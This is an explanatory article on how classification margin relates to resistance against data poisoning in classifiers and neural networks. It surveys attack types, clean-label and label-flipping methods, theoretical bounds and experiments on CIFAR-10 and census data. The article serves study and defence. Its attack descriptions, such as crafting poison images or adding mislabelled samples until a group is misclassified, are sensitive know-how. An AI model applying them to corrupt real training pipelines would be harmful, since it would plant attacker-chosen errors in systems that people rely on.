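# Classification margin and resistance to data poisoning in neural networks

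## What are classification margin and data poisoning?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, relabels or alters some of the training samples so that the finished model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. Classification margin is a loose name for several measures of how clearly a model places an input in its class, or roughly how much would have to change before the model's answer changed. It is unclear whether a larger margin makes an input harder to poison, because a margin describes one finished model and poisoning changes which model training produces. Still, one would expect an attacker to need more bad data to make a network label a plane as a bird if the network classifies that photograph correctly in every training run, with a high score, than if the photograph is blurry and the network often gets it wrong.

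### Scores, classes and the boundary between them

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and computes one number for each class. These numbers are its scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ on input $x$. The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is then the set of inputs at which the two scores tie:

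$$D_{(i,j)} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}$$

When there are more than two classes, a tie matters only where the two tied scores are also the highest ones.

Suppose each input has just two features, so every sample can be drawn as a dot on paper, with red dots on the left and blue dots on the right. A linear classifier draws a straight line between them and classifies everything to its left as red. A neural network can draw a curve that winds between the dots, or even a small loop around one stray dot. A third colour adds more regions, and the borders between regions are the decision boundary. The same idea applies to images, which have thousands of features.

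### Four ways to measure how safe a classification is

Distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest move that carries an input to a tie:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta)$$

For a straight line this is school geometry. For a deep network the boundary is a curved surface in a space of very many dimensions, and computing the exact distance is intractable. Jiang and colleagues therefore use an estimate, which divides the gap between the two scores by the rate at which that gap changes as the input moves:

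$$d(x) \approx \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_2}$$

The same formula works in feature space, where it applies to the numbers that a hidden layer computes from the input, but distances there depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes distances measured between the two layers ten times larger. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each distance by the overall spread of the features at that layer.

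The output margin is simpler. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the model is wrong. Confidence is the probability that the finished model assigns to a class, and the softmax function computes it from all the scores at once:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a model with three classes gives a photograph of a plane scores of 4 for plane, 2 for bird and 1 for ship. The output margin is 4 − 2 = 2. To find the confidence, we take the exponentials of the scores, which are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7 and sum to 64.7. The model therefore assigns plane a probability of 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%, while bird gets 11% and ship 4%. Small changes to the scores can affect the margin and the confidence differently.

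| Scores (plane, bird, ship) | Output margin | Confidence in "plane" |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 79% |
| 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 98% |

In the second row the ship score has risen. The output margin does not change, since bird is still a runner-up at 2, but the confidence falls. The third row comes from doubling every score of the original model. The output margin doubles and the confidence rises to 98%, but no boundary moves, because scores that tied before still tie after doubling. The photograph is therefore exactly as far from the boundary as before, which shows that a model can be confident about an image close to a boundary. Much of the literature blurs this distinction, and Mouton (2024) complains in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that authors use the word "margin" for output margins, distances in input space and distances in hidden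 layers.

The fourth measure, prediction stability, needs more than one model. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different networks. Predictions also shift from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Stability is how consistently a sample gets the same class across runs and epochs. Ten runs of 40 epochs each give 400 predictions for a sample, and if 380 of them correctly classify a plane as a plane, the accuracy for that sample is 95%. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this share ergodic prediction accuracy. Stability and correctness usually go together, but a model can also consistently predict the same wrong class.

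### Moving the boundary instead of the input

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. This moves the model's decision boundary so that the model misclassifies an input the attacker hasn't changed. In the better-known adversarial example, the model is already trained and its boundary is fixed. The attacker instead makes a small change to the input, often too small for a person to see, until the model misclassifies it.

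The difference matters because attackers often have no access to the input they care about. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send its own to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

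In a deep network, the decision boundary in input space can move either because the boundary in feature space moves or because the features themselves change. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on poisoned data, the boundary in feature space rotated by 23 degrees on average. When they retrained all the layers, that boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, but the features changed so that the network mapped the untouched target image to a place among the images of the wrong class. Someone looking only at inputs and predictions couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both an unchanged image is now on the other side of the boundary.

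A large distance to the boundary protects against adversarial examples more or less by definition, since it is how far the attacker has to move the input. It does not guarantee protection against poisoning, which can move the boundary itself. For example, if the boundary is the horizontal axis, a sample at (5, 2) is two units from it and a sample at (50, 6) is six units from it. If poisoned data tilts the boundary upward by 10 degrees around the origin, it rises by 0.9 units at the first sample, which keeps its class, and by 8.8 units at the second, which changes class despite being three times as far from the original boundary. How far the boundary shifts at a given place depends on the learning method and the other data nearby, and the distance measured on the clean model does not account for either. For linear models, one can prove that a wide margin protects a point, but only under conditions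 on these factors.

### Kinds of attack

Attackers differ first in which errors they want to cause. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes each goal by two sets of inputs, those on which the attacker wants errors and those on which the model should keep working so that nobody notices.

| Attack | Where the attacker wants errors | Where the model should still work |
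|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One input, or a few specific ones | Everything else |
| Subpopulation | A group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen | Inputs outside the group |
| Availability (or indiscriminate) | As many inputs as possible | Nowhere in particular |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries a hidden trigger, such as a small patch | All inputs without the trigger |

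Subpopulation attacks are the most recent kind, and Jagielski and colleagues place them between targeted and availability attacks. In one of their experiments, 126 poison samples raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. Availability attacks tend to need far more poison samples, often 10% or 20% of the training data, and the drop in overall accuracy reveals them.

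Backdoor attacks are poorly suited to studying margins because the attacker must also alter the input at test time by adding the trigger. Xu and colleagues exclude them from their study because, they argue, success depends largely on the choice of trigger rather than on the sample under attack. The evidence on margins comes mostly from targeted attacks, with some from subpopulation and availability attacks.

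Attacks also differ in their means. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both. Label flipping gives some training images the wrong class without changing the images. It is crude but strong, because an attacker who controls the labels can add copies of the target under the wrong label and wait for the model to memorise them. For this reason, most research on targeted attacks studies the harder clean-label setting, in which the attacker makes small changes to training images and every label still looks correct to a person. For example, an attacker can adjust an image of a frog so that it still looks like a frog but has nearly the same features in the network as a particular plane. A model that learns to label the altered image a frog may then label the plane a frog too.

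An attacker may add samples to the training set or replace existing ones with altered versions. Xu and colleagues point out that replacement is notably easier for the attacker because each poison sample also removes a clean one. Results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

Data poisoning predates the current popularity of deep learning. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide gap between the classes. In the runs they show, adding one crafted image to 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Neural networks at first seemed harder to poison, but in 2018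 Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated clean-label attacks on them. When only the last layer was retrained, one poison image was enough for each of 1,099 targets, though that layer had more weights than there were training images and so could fit any poison image. When all layers were retrained, starting from a trained network, the attack needed about 50 poison images to succeed about 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch.

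### Budget, success and resistance

The poisoning budget is the number or share of training samples that the attacker may control. A typical budget in experiments on CIFAR-10 is 1%, or 500 of the 50,000 training images. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the network assigns the target the class that the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a plane to be classified as a bird and the network classifies it as a ship, the attempt counts as a failure.

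Xu and colleagues attacked 100 test images of planes, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. They repeated every attack eight times with a budget of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations of image and class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them. Some planes are much harder to poison than others, at least into some classes, and margin might explain this variation.

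From here on, poisoning resistance means the smallest number or share of poison samples that changes the prediction on a target. This definition follows *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023), which measures the difficulty of an attack as the size of the smallest successful poison set divided by the size of the clean training set. In that paper, attacks target groups of samples and succeed once the model misclassifies at least half of the group. The paper excludes groups that the clean model already misclassifies to that extent, because their resistance is zero and gives no information about poisoning.

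Nobody can search every possible poison set for a deep network, so attack experiments give only an upper bound on resistance. If an attack with 200 poison samples succeeds, the resistance is at most 200. If it fails, a better attack with the same number of samples might still succeed. Many studies instead report the success rate at a fixed number of poison samples as a proxy for resistance, which takes less computation than finding the smallest number that works. They usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and training method, to approximate the worst case. A certificate gives a lower bound on resistance by proving that a prediction cannot change while the number of poison samples stays below a stated limit.

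### Three roles for a sample

The claim that a "robust sample" resists poisoning is ambiguous, because the sample could have any of three roles in the attack. It could be the target, the input whose class the attacker wants to change. Targets normally come from outside the training set, so nothing in training works directly to keep them in the right class. The sample could also be a training sample that the attacker relabels or alters, in which case the damage shows up elsewhere. Or it could belong to the clean data that the attacker leaves alone. Clean samples help keep the decision boundary in place, because moving it across them would raise the error that training is meant to reduce. The same image could have any of these roles in different experiments, and its margin may not mean the same thing in each.

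For targets, the hypothesis is that an attacker needs more poison samples to change a sample's class the more stably a clean model classifies it and the farther it lies from the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues already used this idea as a rule of thumb for picking easy targets. They attacked the 50 planes that their network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence, and succeeded 70% of the time, against 53% for planes chosen at random. This result supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the numbers of attacks were small and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations that Shafahi and colleagues offer, which are that points near the boundary need less of a push and that unusual images have few clean neighbours to hold the boundary in place.

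The hypothesis for altered training samples is that tampering with a sample does less harm if the clean model classifies it with a wide margin than if it lies near the boundary. This does not follow from the first hypothesis, and its plausibility depends on the kind of tampering. In a support vector machine, training points far from the boundary on their own side have zero weight in the solution, so moving one slightly changes nothing. But if an attacker flips the label of such a point, it is then far on the wrong side and influences the boundary.

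## Why does a wide margin protect a point in a linear classifier?

A training point with no weight in a support vector machine trained on clean data can still help resist poisoning. If poisoned samples move the boundary past the point, the point starts to pull it back. A wide margin protects against poisoning mainly because it strengthens this pull. A point's protection also depends on how many other clean samples pull the boundary in the same direction.

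### Training as a balance of pulls

Label the two classes +1 and −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights $w$, computes the score $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Multiplying the score by the correct label $y$ gives a number that is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss penalises a sample whenever this number is below 1:

$$\ell(w; x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y\, w \cdot x)$$

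Training minimizes the total loss, subject to a limit on the length of the weights. Each sample with a margin below 1 pulls the weights in the direction $yx$, because moving them that way reduces its loss. A sample with a margin above 1 has no loss and does not pull. The strength of a sample's pull is the length of $x$, whether the classifier gets the sample slightly or badly wrong.

When a linear classifier's weights are optimal, the training points' effects on the boundary balance. Burges's 1998 tutorial on support vector machines compares the boundary to a stiff sheet that the training points press on until the forces cancel. A support vector machine caps the force any single point can exert, so an attacker cannot control the boundary with one extreme sample.

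Some losses allow a larger worst-case error than the hinge loss. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) compares the worst-case error of different losses when a small share of the samples violates the margin. With the hinge loss, the error is at most (1/margin + 1) times that share, so 1% of bad samples and a margin of 0.1 give at most 11% error. The multiplier can grow with the square of 1/margin for the squared hinge loss, and exponentially with 1/margin for the exponential loss. No convex (bowl-shaped) loss has a worst case better than the hinge loss by more than a factor of two.

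The same paper shows the effect of the margin with a small example. The training set has 9,900 clean samples on a line, half of them at $M$ with label +1 and half at $-M$ with label −1. It also has 100 poison samples, half at −1 with label +1 and half at 1 with label −1. The classifier has only one weight to learn. Each clean sample pulls the weight up with strength $M$, and each poison sample pulls it down with strength 1.

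If $M$ is 0.1, the clean samples pull on the weight with a total strength of 990, against 100 from the mislabelled samples, and the classifier gets every clean sample right. If $M$ is 0.01, the clean samples' pull drops to 99, so the weight turns negative and the classifier gets every clean sample wrong, although only 1% of the data is mislabelled. Ben-David and colleagues use this construction to prove that, without a margin, minimising any convex loss can fail almost completely, however small the share of wrong labels.

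### The conditions in Talwar's theorem

With more than one feature, an attacker can turn the boundary in many directions, and the clean samples may not all resist the same turn. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) gives conditions under which they resist enough. Suppose there are $n$ training samples, all within distance 1 of the origin, and a share $\eta$ of them is poison.

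The first condition, margin separability, is that some linear classifier $w^*$ classifies every clean sample correctly, with no clean sample closer than $\gamma$ to its boundary. Training limits the weights to length $1/\gamma$, which is just long enough for $w^*$ to have zero loss on every clean sample.

The second condition is that, in any direction, most samples lie at about the same distance as many others. A sample's distance is measured along the chosen direction and counted as positive if the sample is on the side that matches its label. The "pancake" of a sample contains all the samples whose distance differs from its own by at most $\tau$, where $\tau$ is no more than $\gamma/2$. Pancakes are thin in the chosen direction but unlimited in all the others, so two samples in the same pancake may look nothing alike. They may also belong to different classes, provided each lies about equally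 far on its own correct side. A pancake is dense if it holds at least a share $\rho$ of the clean training samples. Talwar requires that in every direction all but a small share $\beta$ of the clean data have dense pancakes, because the direction in which the poison will turn the boundary is not known in advance.

The last quantity is the sum norm $S$, which measures the combined pull of the poison. Each poison sample gives a vector $yx$, and $S$ is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can produce. $S$ is larger when the poison samples are close together and share a label, because their vectors line up instead of partly cancelling.

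In its simpler form, the theorem guarantees that the trained classifier is right on at least a share $1 - \beta$ of clean data if

$$(1 - \eta)\,\rho\,\gamma\,n > 2S$$

The left side is the number of clean samples in a dense pancake multiplied by the minimum pull of each sample. The error $\beta$ depends only on how many samples lack a dense pancake, so it can be much smaller than the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

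### Why the clean samples win

The proof assumes that the poison has succeeded and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose the trained weights $w$ misclassify a clean sample $z$ that has a dense pancake. Measured along $w$, $z$ is on the wrong side or exactly on the boundary. No sample in its pancake can then be more than $\gamma/2$ on the right side.
2. The weights are no longer than $1/\gamma$, so the score of each of these samples, multiplied by its label, is at most $1/\gamma \times \gamma/2 = 1/2$. This is below 1, so they all pull at full strength, including those that $w$ classifies correctly.
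3. Each of them is at least $\gamma$ from the boundary of $w^*$, so at least $\gamma$ of its pull is in the direction of $w^*$. There are at least $(1-\eta)\rho n$ such samples, and together they pull towards $w^*$ with a strength of at least $(1-\eta)\rho\gamma n$. No other clean sample pulls the opposite way, because $w^*$ classifies all of them correctly.
4. The poison can pull with a strength of at most $S$ in any direction. If $S$ is smaller than the clean pull, the pulls do not cancel, and $w$ cannot be the result of training.

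If the weights have reached their maximum length, the pulls need to cancel only in directions perpendicular to $w$, because the length limit counters any remaining outward pull along $w$. Talwar therefore repeats the argument with the part of $w^*$ that is perpendicular to $w$. Each sample in the pancake still pulls in that direction with a strength of at least $\sqrt{\gamma^2 - \tau^2}$, which is never less than $0.87\gamma$. Any other clean sample that would pull the wrong way scores above 1, so it does not pull. The factor of 2 in the simpler condition more than makes up for the weaker pull, and the exact condition is $(1-\eta)\rho\sqrt{\gamma^2-\tau^2}\,n > S$.

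The proof doesn't require $z$ to be a training sample, so it also covers targets from outside the training set. But $\gamma$, the distance from the boundary to the closest clean sample, describes the whole clean data set, while the hypothesis about targets compares different samples in the same data set. The third step connects the two, because each clean sample's pull towards $w^*$ is its own distance from the boundary of $w^*$, and $\gamma$ is only the smallest of these distances. If all the samples in a target's pancake are three times as far from the boundary as the closest clean sample, the argument guarantees resistance to roughly three times as much poison. The guarantee depends on how far the samples in the pancake are from the boundary, not on how far the target itself is.

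### How much poison is that?

Suppose there are 10,000 training samples and the attacker can place poison anywhere within distance 1 of the origin. The worst case is a pile of identical samples at the edge, for which $S = \eta n$. The simpler condition then becomes

$$\eta < \frac{\rho\gamma}{2 + \rho\gamma}$$

| Margin $\gamma$ | Density $\rho$ | Poison samples tolerated (simpler condition) | Poison samples tolerated (exact condition, $\tau = \gamma/2$) |
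|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 99 | 170 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 196 | 334 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49 | 85 |

Doubling the margin roughly doubles the amount of poison the classifier is certain to withstand, and halving the density roughly halves that amount. These amounts are lower bounds, so an attack with 200 samples might still fail in the first row.

Changing the margin while holding the density fixed is a simplification. A wider margin allows thicker pancakes, which hold more samples, so $\rho$ may rise along with $\gamma$ and the benefit may be larger than the table shows. But if the margin is wide only because the data are more spread out, the pancakes may become emptier. Talwar notes that the proof requires dense pancakes only in the direction of the trained weights, which is easier to check on clean validation data than every direction.

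### Flipped labels do much less damage

An attacker who can flip labels but cannot move the samples has much less influence. An attacker who creates new samples can put them all at the same point, so that each one adds a full unit to the norm of the sum. In a round cluster in $d$ dimensions, however, the sample vectors point in many different directions, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each vector's length lies along any given direction. With 10,000 features, each flipped sample contributes about 0.01 along that direction instead of 1.

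The attacker can flip the samples whose vectors align best. Talwar uses a known result about random matrices to show that this raises the norm of the vectors' sum by only a logarithmic factor. The norm is then about $\eta n/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\eta n$. If the margin is also a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$, the condition no longer depends on the dimension, and the classifier tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels with almost no loss of accuracy.

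A margin of this size is a mild requirement, since most random points in $d$ dimensions are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from any given boundary. The assumptions about the clusters are more restrictive. There must be only a few clusters, each must be log-concave (a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian), and their centres cannot be much farther from the origin than the margin. The limit on distance matters because samples from a distant cluster all lie in roughly the same direction, so their arrows line up again when the attacker flips their labels.

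### A wide margin does not protect a small group

In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio proved in 2011 that no method based on minimising a convex loss can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ if the share of arbitrary poison is more than a constant times $\varepsilon\gamma$. This looks much worse than Talwar's result, where the tolerated share is of the order of $\rho\gamma$ and need not shrink with the target error. The results differ because Long and Servedio assume a margin but make no assumption about density.

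A slightly simplified version of the paper's example has 10,000 clean samples, all with label +1. Of these, 200 are at (0.1, 0) and 9,800 are at (0, 1). The boundary with the widest margin is the line $10x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and both groups are about 0.1 from it. An attacker then adds samples at (1, 0) with label −1. The small group has a total pull of 200 × 0.1 = 20 on the classifier, and each poison sample has an opposite pull of 1, so 21 poison samples are enough to make the classifier get all 200 wrong. The attacker needs about 9,800 to do the same to the large group.

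The two groups are equally far from the boundary, but one is more than 400 times as resistant to poisoning as the other. Part of this difference comes from the groups' sizes, and the rest comes from their positions, because samples close to the origin have short vectors and influence the classifier weakly. Talwar's theorem is nearly exact for the small group, where it guarantees that 19 poison samples will fail.

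Convex losses are only part of the problem. Long and Servedio also give an algorithm that does not minimise a convex loss, but it increases the share of poison that can be tolerated by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. They also cite a more general limit. If the clean data can have any distribution, no method can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ when the share of arbitrary poison is more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For an error of 1%, that is just under 1% of the training data.

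An attacker can pick a small group of points and add as many mislabelled copies as the group has clean members. The learner can't tell from the training set which half is genuine, so it can only guess. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, proves that this attack still works on data that have a margin and consist of log-concave clusters, as long as some cluster is small enough. No method can then guarantee an expected error on clean data below $\eta/(2(1-\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the poisoned fraction of the training set. With 100 poison samples out of 10,000, this bound is about 0.5%, however wide the margin is.

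### Margin and density are both necessary

Results on Massart noise also confirm that neither a wide margin nor plenty of nearby points is enough alone. Under Massart noise, each label flips with a probability that can vary from sample to sample but stays below a fixed limit, which is less harmful than an attacker choosing exactly which labels to flip. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) considers points spread evenly over a disc, which have many neighbours but no margin. It shows that minimising the hinge loss may not lead to the best classifier, even with very low noise and unlimited data. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) considers a wide margin with an arbitrary distribution, where minimising a convex loss can do no better than chance.

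A better algorithm would not necessarily help, because the problem is also computationally hard in general. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that if certain well-studied lattice problems are hard, then so is finding a classifier nearly as good as the best linear one when the labels can be arbitrary. Under the same assumption, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best error on $d$-dimensional Gaussian data without a margin takes time at least about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$.

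A margin makes the problem easier, but it remains hard in the worst case. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) studies algorithms that must output a linear classifier whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible at margin $\gamma$. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, their running time must grow exponentially in roughly $1/\gamma^2$. This result concerns worst-case data, which Talwar's density condition rules out.

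### Newer algorithms for arbitrary poison

With plain hinge loss, the amount of arbitrary poison that Talwar's theorem tolerates shrinks in proportion to the margin, because the attacker can point all the poisoned samples in the same direction. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, removes this dependence with an extra step before training. The algorithm gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance of the data is small in every direction. Poisoned samples that lie far out in the same direction increase the variance in that direction, so the algorithm has to lower their weights. Training then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

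Shen proves that this algorithm tolerates a constant share of arbitrarily poisoned samples on log-concave clusters if the margin is at least on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sqrt{d}$. It was the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee, but the share is $2^{-32}$, or less than one sample in four billion. For a training set of 10,000 samples with a margin of 0.1, Talwar's guarantee for the plain hinge loss is far more useful.

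Later papers have improved the constant and extended the method. In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Zeng and Shen (2025) treat cases where only a few features matter. Their version needs far fewer training samples and tolerates a malicious share of $2^{-28}$. They say more careful proofs could raise this share to $2^{-9}/k^2$ for data with $k$ clusters.

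*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) allows more than two classes and a stronger attacker, who sees the clean training set and chooses which samples to replace. Its algorithm first groups the data into clusters and throws out every sample whose label differs from the majority in its cluster. It then minimises the hinge loss on what remains. For $k$ classes, the algorithm tolerates the replacement of a fraction $1/(2^{12}k^2)$ of the samples, or about one in 16,000 for two classes and one in 410,000 for ten. The margin must be several times wider than the typical radius of a cluster, so that each cluster lies entirely in one class.

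Li explains why the constant in Shen's method is so small. A filter based only on variance cannot catch poison that the attacker hides among genuine samples in a small, distant cluster. The combined pull of such poison, measured in units of the data's spread, can be of order $\sqrt{\eta}\,n$ rather than $\eta n$. If 1% of the samples are poison, they can therefore pull about as hard as 10% would at a distance of one unit.

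A filter that also checks fourth powers of the distances reduces the pull to the order of $\eta^{3/4}n$. Higher powers reduce it further but take much longer to run. Even then, Li's proof never covers a share of poison above $\rho/4$, so the density of the pancakes still limits the guarantee. Nobody has yet found the exact share of arbitrary poison at which learning on such data fails. Li conjectures that it is proportional to the margin divided by the spread of the clusters.

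## Is distance to the boundary enough to predict resistance in linear models?

For a linear classifier, the distance from a sample to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. Output margin and logistic regression confidence therefore rank correctly classified samples in the same order as distance, so if distance fails to predict resistance, they fail too. Prediction stability doesn't help either, because repeated training runs on the same data give almost identical linear classifiers.

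Talwar's theorem suggests that distance is not enough to predict resistance, because its guarantee also depends on how many clean samples lie at a similar distance. In experiments, datasets whose classes lie far apart are harder to poison on average, but within one dataset, two groups at about the same distance from the boundary can differ in resistance by a factor of two.

### Poisoning 12,317 groups

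Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two features and two clusters of points, one per class. They used 13 different gaps between the clusters, 11 levels of random labelling and ten random draws of each combination. A clustering algorithm then split each dataset into 16 parts, and the negative samples in each part formed one group to attack. After dropping the groups with zero resistance, they attacked each of the remaining 12,317 in a linear support vector machine.

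The attack starts from a target model, which is a classifier that misclassifies the group. It adds poison samples one at a time, always choosing the sample that the current model fits worst compared with the target model, until the current model misclassifies half of the group. The difficulty of an attack, measured as the ratio of poison samples to clean ones, depends heavily on the target model. For one group, the attack needed 87 poison samples with a good target model and 647 with a bad one. Rose and colleagues tried several target models for each group and kept the attack that needed the fewest poison samples, but the results are only upper bounds on resistance.

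On average, difficulty rose with the gap between the classes and fell with the share of random labels. In a poorly separated dataset, the hardest of the four groups shown took only 70 poison samples for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the four groups shown ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%, so difficulty can vary a lot between groups even when the gap between the classes is wide.

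To explain this variation, Rose and colleagues tested four properties of each group:

- the clean model's accuracy on the group
- the clean model's loss on the group
- the group's size
- the extra loss on the clean training data when a model misclassifies the group, compared with the clean model

Only the extra loss correlated strongly with difficulty. Accuracy and hinge loss did not, but this is weaker evidence against distance than it seems, because both stop changing once a group is beyond the margin on the correct side. A group just beyond the margin and a group far beyond it both have 100% accuracy and zero hinge loss.

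A direct comparison of two groups in the same dataset is more convincing. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, and they were similar in size and roughly the same distance from the boundary. Yet attacking one took only half as many poison samples as attacking the other.

The differences are also large on real data. The Adult dataset contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article from 2022, the same three researchers attacked groups of low earners. They needed 1,490 poison samples for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, although the clean model classified both groups perfectly. Size may explain some of this gap, since "never married" is a much broader category. But they also compared two similarly sized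 groups of women in clerical jobs, both classified perfectly by the clean model. The attack required poison equal to 7% of the training set for the group with the relationship status "not in family" and 2% for the "unmarried" group.

### Collateral damage

The extra loss predicts difficulty because a linear boundary is straight and can rarely misclassify one group without misclassifying other samples too. If the group lies at the edge of its cluster, a slightly tilted line can cut it off while leaving nearly all the other samples on the correct side. If the group lies in the middle of a round cluster, any line that puts most of it on the wrong side also misclassifies about half of the cluster. The clean samples on the wrong side then pull the boundary back, so the attacker has to outweigh them all. The interactive article calls these extra errors "collateral damage" and shows a group in the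 middle of a cluster that took more than 800 poison samples.

The correlation is partly built into the experiment, because the attack steers towards the same kind of target model that Rose and colleagues used to measure the extra loss. But some link must exist for any attack. Let $\theta$ be the clean model, $\theta'$ the poisoned model and $L$ the total loss on the clean training data. Training chose $\theta'$ because it has the lowest loss on the clean and poison samples together. Whatever $\theta'$ loses on the clean samples, it must therefore win back on the poison. If switching from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ lowers the loss on any one poison sample by at most $D$, the number of poison samples $p$ must satisfy

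$$p \ \ge\ \frac{L(\theta') - L(\theta)}{D}$$

If every model that misclassifies the group adds at least 300 to the clean loss, and one poison sample can offset at most 3 of that increase, the attacker needs at least 100 poison samples. This calculation leaves out the small penalty on the length of the weights.

The distance from the clean model's boundary to the group does not appear in this formula, but it matters indirectly because a boundary that has to move farther usually crosses more clean samples. Distance is therefore a rough proxy for the number of clean samples in between, and it is misleading when there are few.

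The labels of nearby samples matter too. Rose and colleagues compared Adult groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, and found that attacks tended to be easier when more people with the same attributes were high earners. The attacker wants the model to predict a high income for the whole group, so these people's labels help the attack. But groups with similar shares of high earners still differed a lot in how hard they were to attack.

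Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* without assuming a particular training method. If an attacker has corrupted up to a given share of the training data, the only predictions any learner could guarantee to be correct are roughly those on which all classifiers with low error agree. When two classifiers both fit the data well but disagree about a point, corrupted samples could account for the errors of either one, so the learner cannot determine which is correct.

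When linear boundaries pass through the origin and the data are spread evenly around it, a classifier has low error only if its boundary makes a small angle with the true one. A point is therefore safe if it lies at a large angle to the true boundary. This is why a tilt of 10 degrees in the earlier example changed the class of (50, 6), which is 7 degrees from the horizontal axis, but not of (5, 2), which is 22 degrees from it.

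Collateral damage protects a group only if the boundary is stiff, because a more flexible model can bend its boundary around the group without changing how it classifies the neighbours. *Fragile Giants* (2024) compares models under the same kind of label-flipping attack and finds that a two-layer neural network with 300 nodes is significantly more sensitive than simpler models.

### Why some whole datasets resist

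The quantity $D$ in the formula depends on where the attacker may place poison. A poison sample far on the wrong side of the boundary has a large loss under the clean model, so it can outweigh many clean samples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in availability attacks.

They describe a dataset by three factors, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights:

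- **Separation** is the distance between the averages of the two classes.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation within the classes.
- **Room for poison** is the distance between the two most extreme positions where the attacker may place a sample. For images, the limits come from the range of valid pixel values.

Their Theorem 5.7 gives an upper bound on the damage from even the best possible attack. If $h_c$ is the clean model, $h_p$ the poisoned model and $\epsilon$ the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean ones, then for the hinge loss

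$$\text{error}(h_p) \ \le\ L(h_c) + \epsilon\,(1 + \text{room})$$

where $L$ is now the average loss on clean data. The proof again compares the two models on the poisoned data. The poisoned model minimises the combined loss, so it does at least as well on that data as the clean model would. The clean model's loss on a poison sample is at most 1 plus the room. Every misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the loss is also a limit on the error. If the clean loss is 0.05, the room is 4 and the attacker adds 3% poison, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 5, or 20%.

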